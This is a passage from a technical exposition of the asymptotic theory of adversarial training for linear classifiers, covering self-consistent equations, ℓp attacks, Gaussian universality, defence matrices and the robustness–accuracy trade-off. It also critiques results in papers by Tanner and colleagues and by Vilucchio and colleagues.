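V̂ = −α·E[∂f/∂ω]

P̂ = (α·ε_t/√P)·E[y·f].

The bracket in the first equation is the part of the teacher's score that ω does not predict, so m̂ is large when the pulls still carry information about the teacher. Tanner and colleagues write m̂ with a derivative of the label probabilities, which is equivalent through integration by parts.

The loss equations contain no covariance, attack or penalty matrix, so someone comparing two regularizers changes only Σw in Λ, and someone comparing two losses changes only the loss equations. In the Block Feature Model with a ridge penalty, the traces become short sums over blocks. For example, V is the sum over blocks ℓ of φ_ℓψ_ℓ/(λ + V̂ψ_ℓ + P̂Δ_ℓ).

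The trace forms in both papers' appendices are a better starting point for programming the equations than the versions in the theorems, which use eigenvalues and contain misprints, including an extra power of the data variance in P. The factor in front of P̂ also differs between the papers. Tanner and colleagues print half the value above, in one place with a minus sign, and Vilucchio and colleagues print twice the value. The gradient of the training loss confirms the value given here, which is positive, as the strength of a penalty should be.

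### A case that works out by hand

For the linear loss g(t) = −t, every pull equals 1 and the equations need no computer. Suppose that the data, the attacks and the ridge penalty are all isotropic, that labels are noiseless and that ρ = 1. Then f = y, and the second half gives V̂ = 0, q̂ = α and m̂ = α√(2/π). The matrix Λ is a multiple of the identity, so it changes the length of ŵ but not its direction, and the correlation with the teacher's score is

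c = √(2α/(π + 2α)).

This is easy to check directly, because the learned weights are then proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. (The training budget must be small enough that the best weights are not simply zero.)

At α = 1, the correlation is 0.62 and the clean error is 28.6%. With a test budget of ε_g = 0.2, the boundary error is 8.4%. At α = 10, the correlation is 0.93, the clean error drops to 12.0%, and the boundary error rises slightly to 9.5%. Robust error falls from 37.0% to 21.5%. Other losses change these values and introduce the curvature term V̂Σx, through which the data covariance starts to compete with the penalties.

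### What remains with plentiful data

As α grows, m̂, V̂ and P̂ grow in proportion to it, because each is α times an average, whereas the noise term √q̂ grows only like √α. Relative to the signal, the noise in ŵ therefore shrinks like 1/√α, and what remains is

ŵ ∝ (λΣw + V̂Σx + P̂Σt)⁻¹Σxw⋆.

The formula also follows from the gradient equation without the rest of the theory. When n is much larger than d, the sum Σᵢ hᵢyᵢxᵢ/√d is close to its expected value. For Gaussian x and any smooth function F of the two scores, integration by parts gives

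E[x·F(z, s)] = Σx(w⋆·E[∂F/∂z] + ŵ·E[∂F/∂s])/√d.

Apply this with F equal to the pull times the label, averaged over label noise. The derivative with respect to the teacher's score produces m̂Σxw⋆, and the derivative with respect to the learned score produces −V̂Σxŵ. The gradient equation becomes

(λΣw + P̂Σt)ŵ = m̂Σxw⋆ − V̂Σxŵ,

and moving the last term to the left gives the result.

If λ stays fixed while α grows, V̂ and P̂ eventually become so much larger than λ that the regularizer drops out of the formula. Tanner and colleagues keep it in by letting λ grow in proportion to α. The penalty from the training attack doesn't require this scaling because P̂ already grows with the data. A training attack can therefore still affect the direction of ŵ at large α, when an ordinary regularizer of fixed strength cannot.

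If there is no training attack and λ is negligible, the formula reduces to ŵ ∝ w⋆, so ordinary training recovers the teacher's direction. The same happens if Σt is a multiple of Σx. If it isn't, adversarial training can tilt the learned weights away from the teacher, mostly by shrinking them along directions where the defence matrix is large relative to the data variance.

The growth rates hold except when labels are noiseless and ε_t = 0. In that case, the learned weights themselves keep growing with α, and the expansion that Tanner and colleagues use is no longer valid.

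### Attacks in an ℓp norm

For ℓp attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues work with isotropic data and the penalty λ‖w‖_r^r. They replace the quadratic statistic P by the average of |ŵⱼ|^p⋆ over the features, where p⋆ is the dual exponent. An attack of size ε then shifts the score by

ε‖ŵ‖_p⋆/√d = ε·d^(1/p⋆ − 1/2)·P^(1/p⋆).

This stays bounded as d grows only if ε is proportional to d^(1/2 − 1/p⋆). For an ℓ2 attack, p⋆ is 2 and the budget is constant. For an ℓ∞ attack, p⋆ is 1, which gives the 1/√d scaling of Taheri and colleagues. Written as ε = ε₀/√d, an ℓ∞ budget with ε₀ = 0.5 and 784 features of unit variance allows each feature to move by about 0.018. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro add that a budget that shrank any faster would leave the attack too weak to matter. (The scaling condition printed in the 2026 paper divides by the power of d where it should multiply.)

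The formulas for clean and boundary error keep their form, with reach ε₀P^(1/p⋆)/√q. The equations for the loss change only in the size of the margin shift and the factor in front of P̂. The matrix Λ, however, has no counterpart, because powers other than 2 don't lead to linear equations. Each learned weight instead solves a small problem of its own. It minimises

½V̂w² − γw + λ|w|^r + P̂|w|^p⋆,

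where γ = m̂w⋆ⱼ + √q̂·ξⱼ is the noisy signal about feature j.

So the training attack again adds a penalty of strength P̂, this time in the shape of the dual norm. For an ℓ∞ attack with a ridge penalty (r = 2), the solution is

ŵⱼ = sign(γ)·max(|γ| − P̂, 0)/(V̂ + 2λ).

Any feature whose signal is weaker than P̂ gets a weight of exactly zero, which never happens with a ridge penalty alone. With an ℓ1 penalty (r = 1), the threshold becomes λ + P̂ and the denominator becomes V̂, so the regularizer and the attack act through the same term. But P̂, V̂ and the noise all change with the regularizer, so this doesn't imply that ℓ1 is the best choice.

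### Two routes to a proof

Vilucchio and colleagues, like Taheri and colleagues before them, use a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices that goes back to the mathematician Yehoram Gordon. To apply it, they treat the scores of the training examples as separate variables and use a vector u of multipliers to tie them to the weights. The random data then enter only through a product uᵀGw, where G is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. The theorem compares two problems:

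min over w, max over u, of uᵀGw + ψ(w, u)

min over w, max over u, of ‖w‖₂·gᵀu + ‖u‖₂·hᵀw + ψ(w, u).

Here g and h are single Gaussian vectors, and ψ contains the non-random terms. The second problem has d + n random numbers instead of d × n. If ψ is convex in w and concave in u, and w and u both range over bounded convex sets, the probability that the first optimum lies further than t from any given value is at most twice the corresponding probability for the second. So if the second optimum converges, the first converges to the same limit.

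The second problem is much easier, because the weights enter it only through norms and inner products. Vilucchio and colleagues reduce it to an optimisation over eight scalars, and setting the derivatives to zero yields the self-consistent equations. The attack also brings a norm into the loss, which they handle by making P a separate variable and enforcing its definition with the multiplier P̂. They also show that, at finite size, the probability that statistics of ŵ deviate from the Gaussian description by more than e is at most a constant times exp(−c₁ne⁴)/e², for some positive constant c₁.

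Tanner and colleagues instead use an algorithm called approximate message passing, which alternates between updating the scores and updating the weights. A naive scheme reuses the same data matrix at every step, so its errors become correlated with the data. Approximate message passing subtracts a correction that removes this correlation, so each iterate looks like signal plus fresh Gaussian noise. A short recursion called state evolution, which Javanmard and Montanari proved in 2013, tracks the strength of the signal and the noise from one step to the next.

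For adversarial training, Tanner and colleagues add an update of P and P̂ to every round. If the algorithm converges, its output minimises the training loss, and the fixed point of state evolution gives the self-consistent equations. The algorithm can also compute ŵ for an actual dataset. They rederive the equations with the replica method from statistical physics, which is quicker but not rigorous.

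### Solving the equations

The equations generally have no closed-form solution, so Vilucchio and colleagues solve them numerically by iteration. They start from random values, compute the hatted numbers from the others, compute the others from the hatted numbers, and repeat. To speed up convergence, they damp each step by taking a weighted average of the old and new values. They stop when no number changes by more than 10⁻⁵. Each round requires a one-dimensional minimisation for the proximal operator and a few numerical integrals. They find the best λ with a further one-dimensional search, which runs the whole procedure for each λ it tries.

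None of their runs took more than a day of processor time on a desktop computer. Once the spectra are specified, the computing time no longer depends on d, so it is practical to scan many regularizers and attack budgets. The predictions also agree well with simulations at moderate sizes. Taheri and colleagues found that their predictions for ℓ∞ attacks on a Gaussian mixture closely matched the results, averaged over 20 runs, of classifiers trained by gradient descent on only 200 features.

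The approach has been extended in two directions since 2025. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro use the same asymptotics for attacks that must preserve the teacher's label, which requires a two-dimensional integral. Sabelli describes the course of ℓ2 training with coupled differential equations, whose number grows with d because the weights evolve at a different rate along each eigenvector of the covariance. For least squares with a single Gaussian class, these reduce to two coupled integral equations, one for the clean risk and one for the squared length of the weights. If the ratio of the length of the weights to the square root of the risk converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression whose strength depends on that ratio. This ridge penalty is closely related to P̂, which is also determined by training.

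### What the assumptions exclude

The assumption that all matrices share eigenvectors is restrictive. An isotropic attack always satisfies it, but an attacker who can tamper with only one of two correlated sensors with equal variance violates it. The eigenvectors of the covariance are the sum and difference of the two readings, while those of the attack matrix are the individual sensors, so the theorem of Vilucchio and colleagues does not cover this case. They point out that common eigenvectors arise naturally in some signal-processing problems, but tampering with single features of correlated data is also an obvious threat.

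Tanner and colleagues state their result for arbitrary positive definite matrices, but their equations use only the diagonal entries of the attack and defence matrices in the eigenbasis of the data covariance. This discards information unless the off-diagonal entries are zero, so in practice the formulas need the same assumption. The result also requires that the attack and defence matrices do not depend on the teacher weights, which rules out an attacker who learns w⋆ and uses it to design the attack matrix.

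The loss must be convex and never increase with the margin, as is true of the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. Squared error on the margin is excluded because it penalises margins above 1, so the worst perturbation for an example with such a margin could be one that increases it. Convexity also excludes neural networks with trained hidden layers, whose loss can have many local minima.

Both papers also assume that the covariance eigenvalues settle into a limiting distribution as d grows, and Taheri and colleagues further require them to stay between two positive constants. Natural images violate this second requirement because their variances follow a power law and approach zero. Tanner and colleagues apply their formulas to power-law spectra anyway.

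Finally, the labels come from a linear teacher, with at most random noise added. If the true rule is nonlinear, even the best linear classifier makes systematic mistakes that the formulas don't account for.

### Do the inputs have to be Gaussian?

The theory assumes Gaussian data, but pixels, word counts and medical measurements are not Gaussian. Its practical value therefore depends on how much the assumption matters. In many high-dimensional problems it matters little, because replacing the data with Gaussian data that has the same mean and covariance leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit, a property called Gaussian universality.

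The errors depend on the data through scores, which are sums of many terms. If no small group of features dominates the sum, a score is close to Gaussian even if the features are not. In *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2022) showed that universality holds when the learned weights lie in a set of vectors whose scores are approximately Gaussian. They found excellent agreement in simulations, even for a non-convex training problem. Their result applies in the regime of interest here, where training and test error differ widely.

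Universality has taken longer to prove for some common methods. *Entrywise dynamics and universality of general first order methods* (2024), which approaches the problem through the iterates of optimisation algorithms, describes regularized logistic regression as an open case, years after the exact Gaussian results. Vilucchio and colleagues cite several universality results to support their Gaussian assumption. One of these, *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023), refers in its subtitle to "the extents and limits of universality".

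*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies how universality fails by splitting the score of a new input into two parts. One part comes from the average of the learned weights over training sets and keeps any non-Gaussian shape the data give it. The other comes from fluctuations around that average and is Gaussian. With squared loss, Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance still predicted performance correctly, even though the score was not Gaussian. The prediction failed with other losses in the family that the paper tested. The argument is a heuristic extension of the Gaussian comparison theorem, not a proof.

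A non-Gaussian score distribution could matter in adversarial training because the losses used in classification are not squared losses, and the boundary error depends directly on how many scores lie close to zero. As data become plentiful, the fluctuations shrink and smooth the score less. A training attack or an ℓ1 penalty that leaves only a handful of large weights would make the problem worse, since a few features would then dominate the score.

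Universality remains unproved for adversarial training, and Vilucchio and colleagues explicitly leave the proof to others. The evidence for it is numerical. Taheri and colleagues report simulations suggesting that their results extend to sub-Gaussian data, meaning data whose extreme values are no more common than those of a Gaussian. A proof may be close, because once P and P̂ are fixed, adversarial training is an ordinary regularized problem of the kind that existing theorems address. The proof would still have to show that P and P̂ are the same for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

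## Which directions does adversarial training protect?

Adversarial training protects a direction by making the classifier rely on it less. The large-sample formula shows how much less. If the data covariance, the defence matrix and the regularizer share eigenvectors, the formula splits into one equation per eigenvector j:

ŵⱼ ∝ w⋆ⱼ / (V̂ + (λσⱼ + P̂Δⱼ)/ψⱼ).

Here ψⱼ is the data variance along the eigenvector, Δⱼ is the defence eigenvalue and σⱼ is the regularizer's eigenvalue. With a negligible regularizer, this becomes

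ŵⱼ ∝ w⋆ⱼ / (1 + κΔⱼ/ψⱼ), with κ = P̂/V̂.

The weights therefore shrink most in directions where the defence eigenvalue Δⱼ is large relative to the data variance ψⱼ. Only differences in shrinkage between directions change the classifier, so a defence with the same Δⱼ/ψⱼ in every direction preserves the teacher's direction.

The teacher weight does not appear in the denominator, so two directions with the same Δ/ψ lose the same fraction of their weight, even if one matters a great deal for the labels and the other hardly at all. The teacher weights affect the shrinkage only through κ, which is the same for all directions.

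### A two-direction example

Suppose the data have variances 5 and 0.2 in two directions, the teacher weights are (1, 1), the labels are noiseless and λ = 0. The defence and the attack are both uniform, with eigenvalues of 1. For illustration, we set V̂ = 1 and P̂ = 0.2. In a real problem these two values come from the self-consistent equations, and with the logistic loss their ratio would correspond to a training budget ε_t between 0.3 and 0.4.

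The first weight becomes 1/(1 + 0.2/5) ≈ 0.96, and the second becomes 1/(1 + 0.2/0.2) = 0.50. The correlation between the learned score and the teacher's drops from 1 to 0.9956, which raises the clean error from zero to 3.0%. The largest shift an attacker can cause in the score drops from 0.62ε_g to 0.50ε_g standard deviations.

| Test budget ε_g | Robust error, weights (1, 1) | Robust error, weights (0.96, 0.50) |
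|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 46.5% | 38.4% |

Under the teacher's own rule, the second direction accounts for half of the attacker's leverage, because both weights count equally in wᵀΣaw, but for less than 4% of the variance of the score. Halving its weight is therefore a favourable exchange, since it removes much of the leverage and little of the signal.

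However, the tilt improves on the undefended weights only when the attacker's test budget is above about 0.12. Below that, the tilt increases clean error by more than it reduces boundary error.

### Three ways to distribute the defence

The training budget has no lasting effect on a single block of features, so Tanner and colleagues used two blocks, one robust and one non-robust, to test whether the distribution of the defence has a lasting effect. They set the variances to 5 and 0.2 and compared three defence matrices. The matrix with entries (2, 1) puts more of the defence on the robust block, (1, 1) treats both blocks alike, and (1, 2) puts more on the non-robust block. They rescaled each matrix by its trace, so that extra defence in one block reduces the defence in the other. The attack was uniform with ε_g = 0.2, and the loss, ridge penalty and label noise were the same as in their single-block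 experiment.

The three defences led to different errors, even at large α. The more a defence favoured the non-robust block, the higher the clean error and the lower the boundary error. The sum of the two did not consistently rise or fall.

The two-direction example shows the same pattern. The table below rescales each defence so that its entries average 1, and holds V̂ = 1 and P̂ = 0.2 fixed. This is a simplification, because both would change with the defence.

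| Defence entries | Learned weights | Clean error | Robust error, ε_g = 0.2 | Robust error, ε_g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33, 0.67 (favours robust) | 0.95, 0.60 | 2.3% | 8.5% | 40.0% |
| 1, 1 (uniform) | 0.96, 0.50 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 38.4% |
| 0.67, 1.33 (favours non-robust) | 0.97, 0.43 | 3.5% | 8.7% | 37.4% |

At ε_g = 1, favouring the non-robust direction gives the lowest robust error, while at ε_g = 0.2 it gives the highest. So the best distribution depends on how strong the test-time attacker is, even when the attack's shape stays the same. (The budgets are not directly comparable with those in the experiment, where the data covariance is rescaled too. With blocks of equal size, a budget of 0.2 there corresponds to about 0.32 here.)

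An appendix repeats the experiment with the fast gradient method, an attack that needs less computation because it moves each input along one fixed direction instead of finding the worst allowed perturbation. The two attacks are identical for a uniform defence, so any difference in the results comes from the other two defences. The curves looked similar to the original ones, but the gaps between the three defences were wider, and favouring the non-robust block gave the lowest robust error at large α.

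### Are the two blocks equally useful?

In the listed settings, a feature in the robust block is 25 times as useful as one in the non-robust block, although the experiment's caption describes the blocks as equally useful and different only in robustness. Both blocks have teacher variance t = 1, and the product ψt, which determines usefulness per feature, is 5 in the robust block and 0.2 in the non-robust block. The blocks could still be equally useful in total if the non-robust block had 25 times as many features, but the settings do not include the block sizes.

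This affects the size of the trade-off because, with equal block sizes, the non-robust block contributes under 4% of the signal variance, so a defence can suppress it with little loss of clean accuracy. The second teacher weight would have to be 5 instead of 1 for the two directions in the example to be equally useful. The same V̂ and P̂ would then turn teacher weights of (1, 5) into about (0.96, 2.5), and the clean error would be 9.7% instead of 3.0%. Robust error at ε_g = 0.2 would still improve, from 25% to 21%. The direction of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the caption's claim, but the experiment probably understates how much clean accuracy is lost when defending features that are both fragile and important.

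### Why uniform defence already favours non-robust features

In the abstract of the published version, Tanner and colleagues call uniform protection "an inherently effective defence mechanism". They explain that robust features have larger margins, so an equal perturbation affects them less. Under uniform protection (Δ = 1 everywhere), the penalty relative to the variance is 1/ψ, which is 0.2 in the robust direction and 25 times as large, 5, in the non-robust direction.

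The defence described as protecting the robust block has much the same effect. Its entries of 2 and 1 give ratios of 0.4 and 5, so the ratio is still 12.5 times as large for the non-robust block. All three defences in the experiment shift the learned weights towards the robust block, differing only in how far. A defence would shift the weights the other way only if its first entry were more than 25 times its second.

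The word "inherently" is too strong, however. The attack in these experiments is always uniform, so the uniform defence is also the one that matches the attack. The results therefore cannot show whether the defence does well because it is uniform or because it matches the attack.

Suppose instead that the attack eigenvalue is 1 in the high-variance direction but only 0.01 in the low-variance one, perhaps because the second sensor is hard to tamper with. The uniform defence still halves the second weight, which now removes signal without reducing exposure much. At ε_g = 1, the defence raises robust error from 34.1% with the teacher's weights to 34.4%, and clean error from zero to 3.0%.

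A uniform defence depends on the units, as a uniform attack does. If a practitioner first standardises uncorrelated features to unit variance, a uniform defence doesn't favour any of them.

### Power-law spectra

Features of real images have many different variances, not just two. Tanner and colleagues modelled this with 1,000 features, where the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−β). They used equal teacher weights and a uniform attack and defence. With β = 1.5 and plentiful data, adversarial training again lowered the boundary error and raised the clean error. As before, robust error did not always improve.

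The formula suggests that a uniform defence acts unevenly here. With the variances rescaled to average 1 and κ set to 0.2 as in the two-direction example, a feature loses more than half of its weight if its variance is below 0.2. This is true of all 844 features after the first 156, which account for 84% of the attacker's leverage against the teacher's rule but only 3.8% of the signal variance.

In another experiment, Tanner and colleagues varied β in the limit of plentiful data, rescaling the covariance each time to keep the usefulness of the teacher's score fixed. This works with equal teacher weights because the signal variance is the average of the feature variances. A larger β concentrates the variance in the first few features and leaves more of the others exposed to attack.

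An attacker with ε_g = 0.2 cannot move any of the 1,000 features by a full standard deviation at β = 0.5, but can move more than half of them that far at β = 1.5. A uniform defence therefore has more directions to suppress when the spectrum is steep, although those directions then contain little of the signal.

These predictions are for a finite number of features. When β exceeds 1, the first few features hold a fixed share of the total variance no matter how many features there are (the first alone holds 39% at β = 1.5), so the proportional limit only approximates this model.

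### When does it pay to shift the defence?

Proposition 4.2 of the paper is an attempt to turn the three-defence experiment into a theorem. It applies to two blocks under a uniform attack with plentiful data, where ψ₁ > ψ₂, so the first block is more robust. The defence entries are Δ₁ + δ₁ϱ and Δ₂ + δ₂ϱ, where δ₂ = −δ₁ and ϱ is small, so defence moves from one block to the other. The proposition assumes Δ₂ψ₁ ≥ Δ₁ψ₂. Its printed conclusion is that if δ₁ is positive and large enough, the shift raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. According to the proposition, robust error also falls under a further condition, which always holds when ε_g is small.

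The main idea is sound, but the direction of the shift is wrong. A positive δ₁ moves defence from the non-robust block to the robust one, but in the experiment, clean error rose and boundary error fell when defence moved in the opposite direction.

One number, the relative weight on the non-robust block, is enough to check this. Define it as

R = (V̂ + P̂Δ₁/ψ₁)/(V̂ + P̂Δ₂/ψ₂),

so that R = 1 for the teacher. The assumption Δ₂ψ₁ ≥ Δ₁ψ₂ is equivalent to R ≤ 1. (A footnote in the paper describes it as a stronger defence effect in the more robust block, which is also the wrong way round.) If φ₁ and φ₂ are the block sizes and t₁ and t₂ the teacher variances, the attacker's squared reach is ε_g² times

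A/q = (φ₁t₁ + φ₂t₂R²)/(φ₁ψ₁t₁ + φ₂ψ₂t₂R²).

This ratio falls as R falls because the second block has the smaller variance. The correlation with the teacher is highest at R = 1 and also falls as R moves below 1. The lower correlation raises the clean error and, together with the shorter reach, reduces the boundary error. A fall in R therefore produces both effects in the proposition. For fixed V̂ and P̂, R falls when defence moves to the non-robust block, which requires a negative δ₁.

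The expansion in the paper's appendix is consistent with this. In its equations, a positive δ₁ increases both the alignment and the attacker's reach, but the sentence after them attributes this increase to the opposite shift.

The requirement that δ₁ be large enough does not help either. It is apparently meant to make the direct effect of the shift outweigh the changes the shift causes in V̂ and P̂. But to first order, doubling δ₁ doubles both, so its size cannot affect the sign of the result. A complete proof would have to bound the changes in V̂ and P̂.

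They are negligible in one case, when the loss is logistic, the labels are noiseless and the training budget is small. The weights then grow until ε_t√P is about 1.5, and P̂/V̂ is close to 1.4ε_t² whatever the defence matrix. The corrected proposition holds in this case. In other cases it is plausible and the experiment supports it, but the argument in the appendix doesn't prove it.

The claim about small ε_g fails because robust error equals clean error at ε_g = 0, and the shift increases clean error. The shift must therefore also increase robust error when the attacker is weak enough.

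The mistake comes from combining the expansions of the clean and boundary errors. The printed condition follows from them only if the alignment and the reach change at the same positive rate, whereas in the case that the proposition describes, both decrease. Write c for the correlation between the learned score and the label, u for √(A/q), r for the reach ε_gu, and c′ and u′ for the rates at which c and u change with the shift. Robust error then falls if

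2ε_g|u′|·φ(r)·Φ(cr/√(1−c²)) > |c′|·exp(−r²/(2(1−c²)))/(π√(1−c²)),

where φ and Φ without subscripts are the Gaussian density and distribution function. The left side is the gain from the shorter reach and the right side is the loss from worse alignment. At ε_g = 0 the left side is zero and the right side is positive. The ratio of left to right then grows steadily with ε_g, so there is a single threshold. Moving defence towards the non-robust block raises robust error below the threshold and lowers it above.

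In the two-direction example, if V̂ and P̂ stay fixed, the threshold for a small shift away from the uniform defence is ε_g ≈ 0.22. This explains why the non-robust defence came last at ε_g = 0.2 and first at ε_g = 1. It also fits Tanner and colleagues' observation that robust error does not consistently rise or fall.

### Tests on images

Tanner and colleagues also tested the idea on linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. For CIFAR-10 they separated classes 1 and 9 (cars and trucks in the usual numbering), using the first 2,500 principal components. For FashionMNIST they separated odd-numbered from even-numbered classes, using the first 500. They trained the classifiers without an attacker, sorted the components into robust and non-robust ones by the margin-based score, and then attacked each group separately.

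| Attack confined to | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Robust components | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| Non-robust components | 26.45% | 5.95% |
| All components | 26.45% | 6.35% |

On CIFAR-10, attacking the non-robust components raised the error as much as attacking all components. Attacking the robust ones raised it by 0.05 percentage points, which is one image if the test set was the standard 2,000 images of these two classes. The separation was less clear on FashionMNIST, where the non-robust components alone accounted for about 83% of the boundary error and the robust ones for 13%.

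Part of this result comes from the choice of cut-off scores, which Tanner and colleagues picked by hand (2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for FashionMNIST) with this outcome in mind. They don't report how many components fell into each group. An attack confined to a group shifts the score in proportion to the length of the weight vector within that group, so a group containing nearly all the components would almost automatically look fragile. The table does show that components contributing little to the training margins can account for most of the shift an attacker can cause, as they do in the power-law model.

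The comparison of defences is more informative because it doesn't use the cut-off. Tanner and colleagues trained adversarially with three defence matrices, whose entries were uniform, proportional to each component's variance, or inversely proportional to it. They concluded that the uniform and inverse defences work better than the proportional one.

| Defence | Clean error on CIFAR-10 | Clean error on FashionMNIST |
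|---|---|---|
| None | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Proportional to variance | 22.10% | 3.91% |
| Uniform | 19.50% | 3.95% |
| Inverse to variance | 19.65% | 3.92% |

The proportional defence keeps Δ/ψ constant, and the large-sample formula predicts that it does not change the classifier's direction. On both datasets, its clean error is indeed almost the same as without adversarial training. The inverse defence penalizes low-variance components even more than the uniform defence does, since its Δ/ψ grows like 1/ψ². This did not further improve clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the two defences differ by only three images in 2,000.

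The uniform and inverse defences reduced the clean error on CIFAR-10 by more than 2.5 percentage points, whereas the theory for plentiful data predicts an increase. The discrepancy probably arose because there was too little data for the theory to apply. The standard training set has 10,000 images of the two classes, so α was about 4, and a training error of 7.5% against a test error of 22% suggests heavy overfitting.

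At finite α, the learned weights contain sampling noise as well as signal. In the statistical description of ŵ, the ratio of noise to signal in direction j is q̂/(m̂²ψⱼw⋆ⱼ²), so it is highest in the directions with the lowest usefulness ψⱼw⋆ⱼ². If the low-variance components of these images are also the less useful ones, a defence that suppresses them removes more noise than signal. Javanmard and colleagues found a similar benefit in regression with few examples.

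FashionMNIST has 60,000 training images, which makes α about 120 and leaves little noise to remove. The clean errors differ by at most 0.05 percentage points, or five images in 10,000, so they show neither the benefit seen on CIFAR-10 nor the harm predicted for plentiful data.

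## When does robustness cost no accuracy?

With plentiful data, adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy only if it turns the learned weights away from the direction of the teacher weights. Some attacks leave the direction unchanged, either because their geometry matches the data's or because they act only on directions that don't affect the teacher's output. Preserving the direction is not enough in regression, where accuracy also depends on the length of the weights.

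### Attacks shaped like the data

If the defence matrix is a multiple of the data covariance, Σt = aΣx, and λ is negligible, the large-sample formula gives the teacher's direction. Adversarial training then neither raises nor lowers accuracy, unless the budget ε_t is so large that the best weights are zero. With noiseless labels, this happens once ε_t√a reaches √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, because the attacker can then cancel the average margin of even the best-aligned classifier.

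With less data the training budget does matter, but only through the amount of estimation noise. The self-consistent equations give a correlation between the learned score and the teacher's of

1/√(1 + q̂/(m̂²ρ)),

which contains neither the covariance nor the penalty from the attack. The budget enters only by changing q̂ and m̂, much as a different loss function would.

If the test attack also has this shape, so that Σa = bΣx, accuracy and robustness cannot conflict, because the attacker's reach is ε_g√b standard deviations for every classifier. At a fixed reach, better alignment with the teacher always lowers the robust error, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. If the test attack has another shape, a conflict can exist, but a defence proportional to Σx does not address it.

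### Why isotropic data hide the effect

The simplest proportional case is a single block of features with a uniform defence. Tanner and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that, for large α, adversarial training changes both clean and robust error in this model by at most a constant divided by α. Tuning ε_t by cross-validation therefore gains almost nothing when data are plentiful.

The effect of the training budget on clean error fades as α grows. Suppose one training budget gives a noise-to-signal ratio q̂/(m̂²ρ) of 2/α and another gives 3/α, with ρ = 1 and label noise τ = 0.5. At α = 10, the clean errors are 19.6% and 21.3%. At α = 1,000, they differ by only 0.03 percentage points, and both are close to 14.8%, the lowest error possible with this label noise.

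The stated rate holds only with label noise, because the large-α expansion behind the proof fails for ordinary training on noiseless labels. Without label noise, the clean error of an adversarially trained classifier is proportional to its angle from the teacher and falls only as 1/√α, so the difference still vanishes, but more slowly.

Javanmard and colleagues found a trade-off in regression with isotropic data. Tanner and colleagues add that the proposition covers this setting, but it covers only the isotropic data, not the regression task.

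Adversarial training can appear irrelevant in a study of isotropic data under ℓ2 attacks when data are plentiful, because the defence matches the covariance. Isotropic data do not guarantee that match. Under an ℓ∞ attack, training subtracts the same amount from the size of every weight. Teacher weights of (3, 1) might become (2.5, 0.5), which changes the classifier even with unlimited data.

### Attacks on directions the teacher ignores

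If the attacker can move inputs only along one direction u, so that Σa = uuᵀ, and uᵀw⋆ = 0, then no allowed perturbation changes the teacher's score. The teacher's rule therefore has no boundary error, so it is the most robust rule as well as the most accurate.

Training against this attack is harmless whatever the data covariance. Inverting the matrix in the large-sample formula with Σt = uuᵀ and κ = P̂/V̂ gives

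ŵ ∝ w⋆ − [κ·uᵀw⋆/(1 + κ·uᵀΣx⁻¹u)]·Σx⁻¹u,

and the second term vanishes when uᵀw⋆ = 0. With limited data, any weight along u is estimation noise, and removing it improves both errors. Take two uncorrelated features of unit variance and a teacher that uses only the second, and suppose that training returns ŵ = (0.3, 1). If the attacker can move the first feature by 0.5, the clean error is 9.3% and the boundary error 6.8%. Halving the stray weight to 0.15 lowers them to 4.7% and 3.5%.

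A classifier can ignore a direction without losing accuracy if the teacher gives that direction no weight, even if the direction is correlated with the label. For example, a second sensor that noisily copies the first may predict the label quite well on its own, and an attacker may be able to reverse that correlation. The second sensor is then a useful, non-robust feature, but a classifier that has the first sensor can ignore it and be just as accurate.

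Adversarial training with a finite attack budget can remove such weight completely. The dual norm for an attack along a single direction u is |uᵀw|, which has a kink at zero, as an ℓ1 penalty does. The best value of uᵀw is therefore exactly zero once the budget is large enough.

### Attacks on directions the teacher uses

Most attack directions are neither orthogonal to the teacher nor parallel to it. In an appendix, Tanner and colleagues write such a direction as v = w⋆ + u, with u orthogonal to w⋆. For the attack matrix vvᵀ, the attacker's squared leverage is proportional to

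(vᵀŵ)² = (w⋆ᵀŵ)² + 2(w⋆ᵀŵ)(uᵀŵ) + (uᵀŵ)².

Adversarial training with Σt = uuᵀ, or a ridge penalty on that direction alone, pushes uᵀŵ towards zero and so removes the last two terms. The first term remains, and on isotropic data it is proportional to m², the squared alignment with the teacher. Tanner and colleagues attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to this term.

They correctly identify the robustness that can be gained without losing accuracy, but they describe the remaining choice loosely. They write that the first term can be reduced only by shrinking ŵ, but shrinking ŵ does not help a classifier, which must change direction instead. Changing direction can reduce the attack's effect because the middle term can be negative. If uᵀŵ = −w⋆ᵀŵ, then vᵀŵ = 0 and the attack has no effect, although the classifier no longer points along the teacher.

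In a two-feature example, the data are isotropic with unit variance, the labels are noiseless and the teacher weights are (0.6, 0.8). The attacker can move only the first feature, by up to 0.5. Training against this attack with plentiful data gives weights proportional to (0.6/(1 + κ), 0.8), where κ grows with the attack budget used in training.

| κ | Learned weights | Clean error | Robust error |
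|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.80 | 0% | 23.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.40, 0.80 | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.80 | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.80 | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Very large | 0, 0.80 | 20.5% | 20.5% |

As κ increases, the boundary error falls to zero, but the robust error is lowest at a κ of about 1. Above that value, the classifier loses more signal than the attacker could have exploited.

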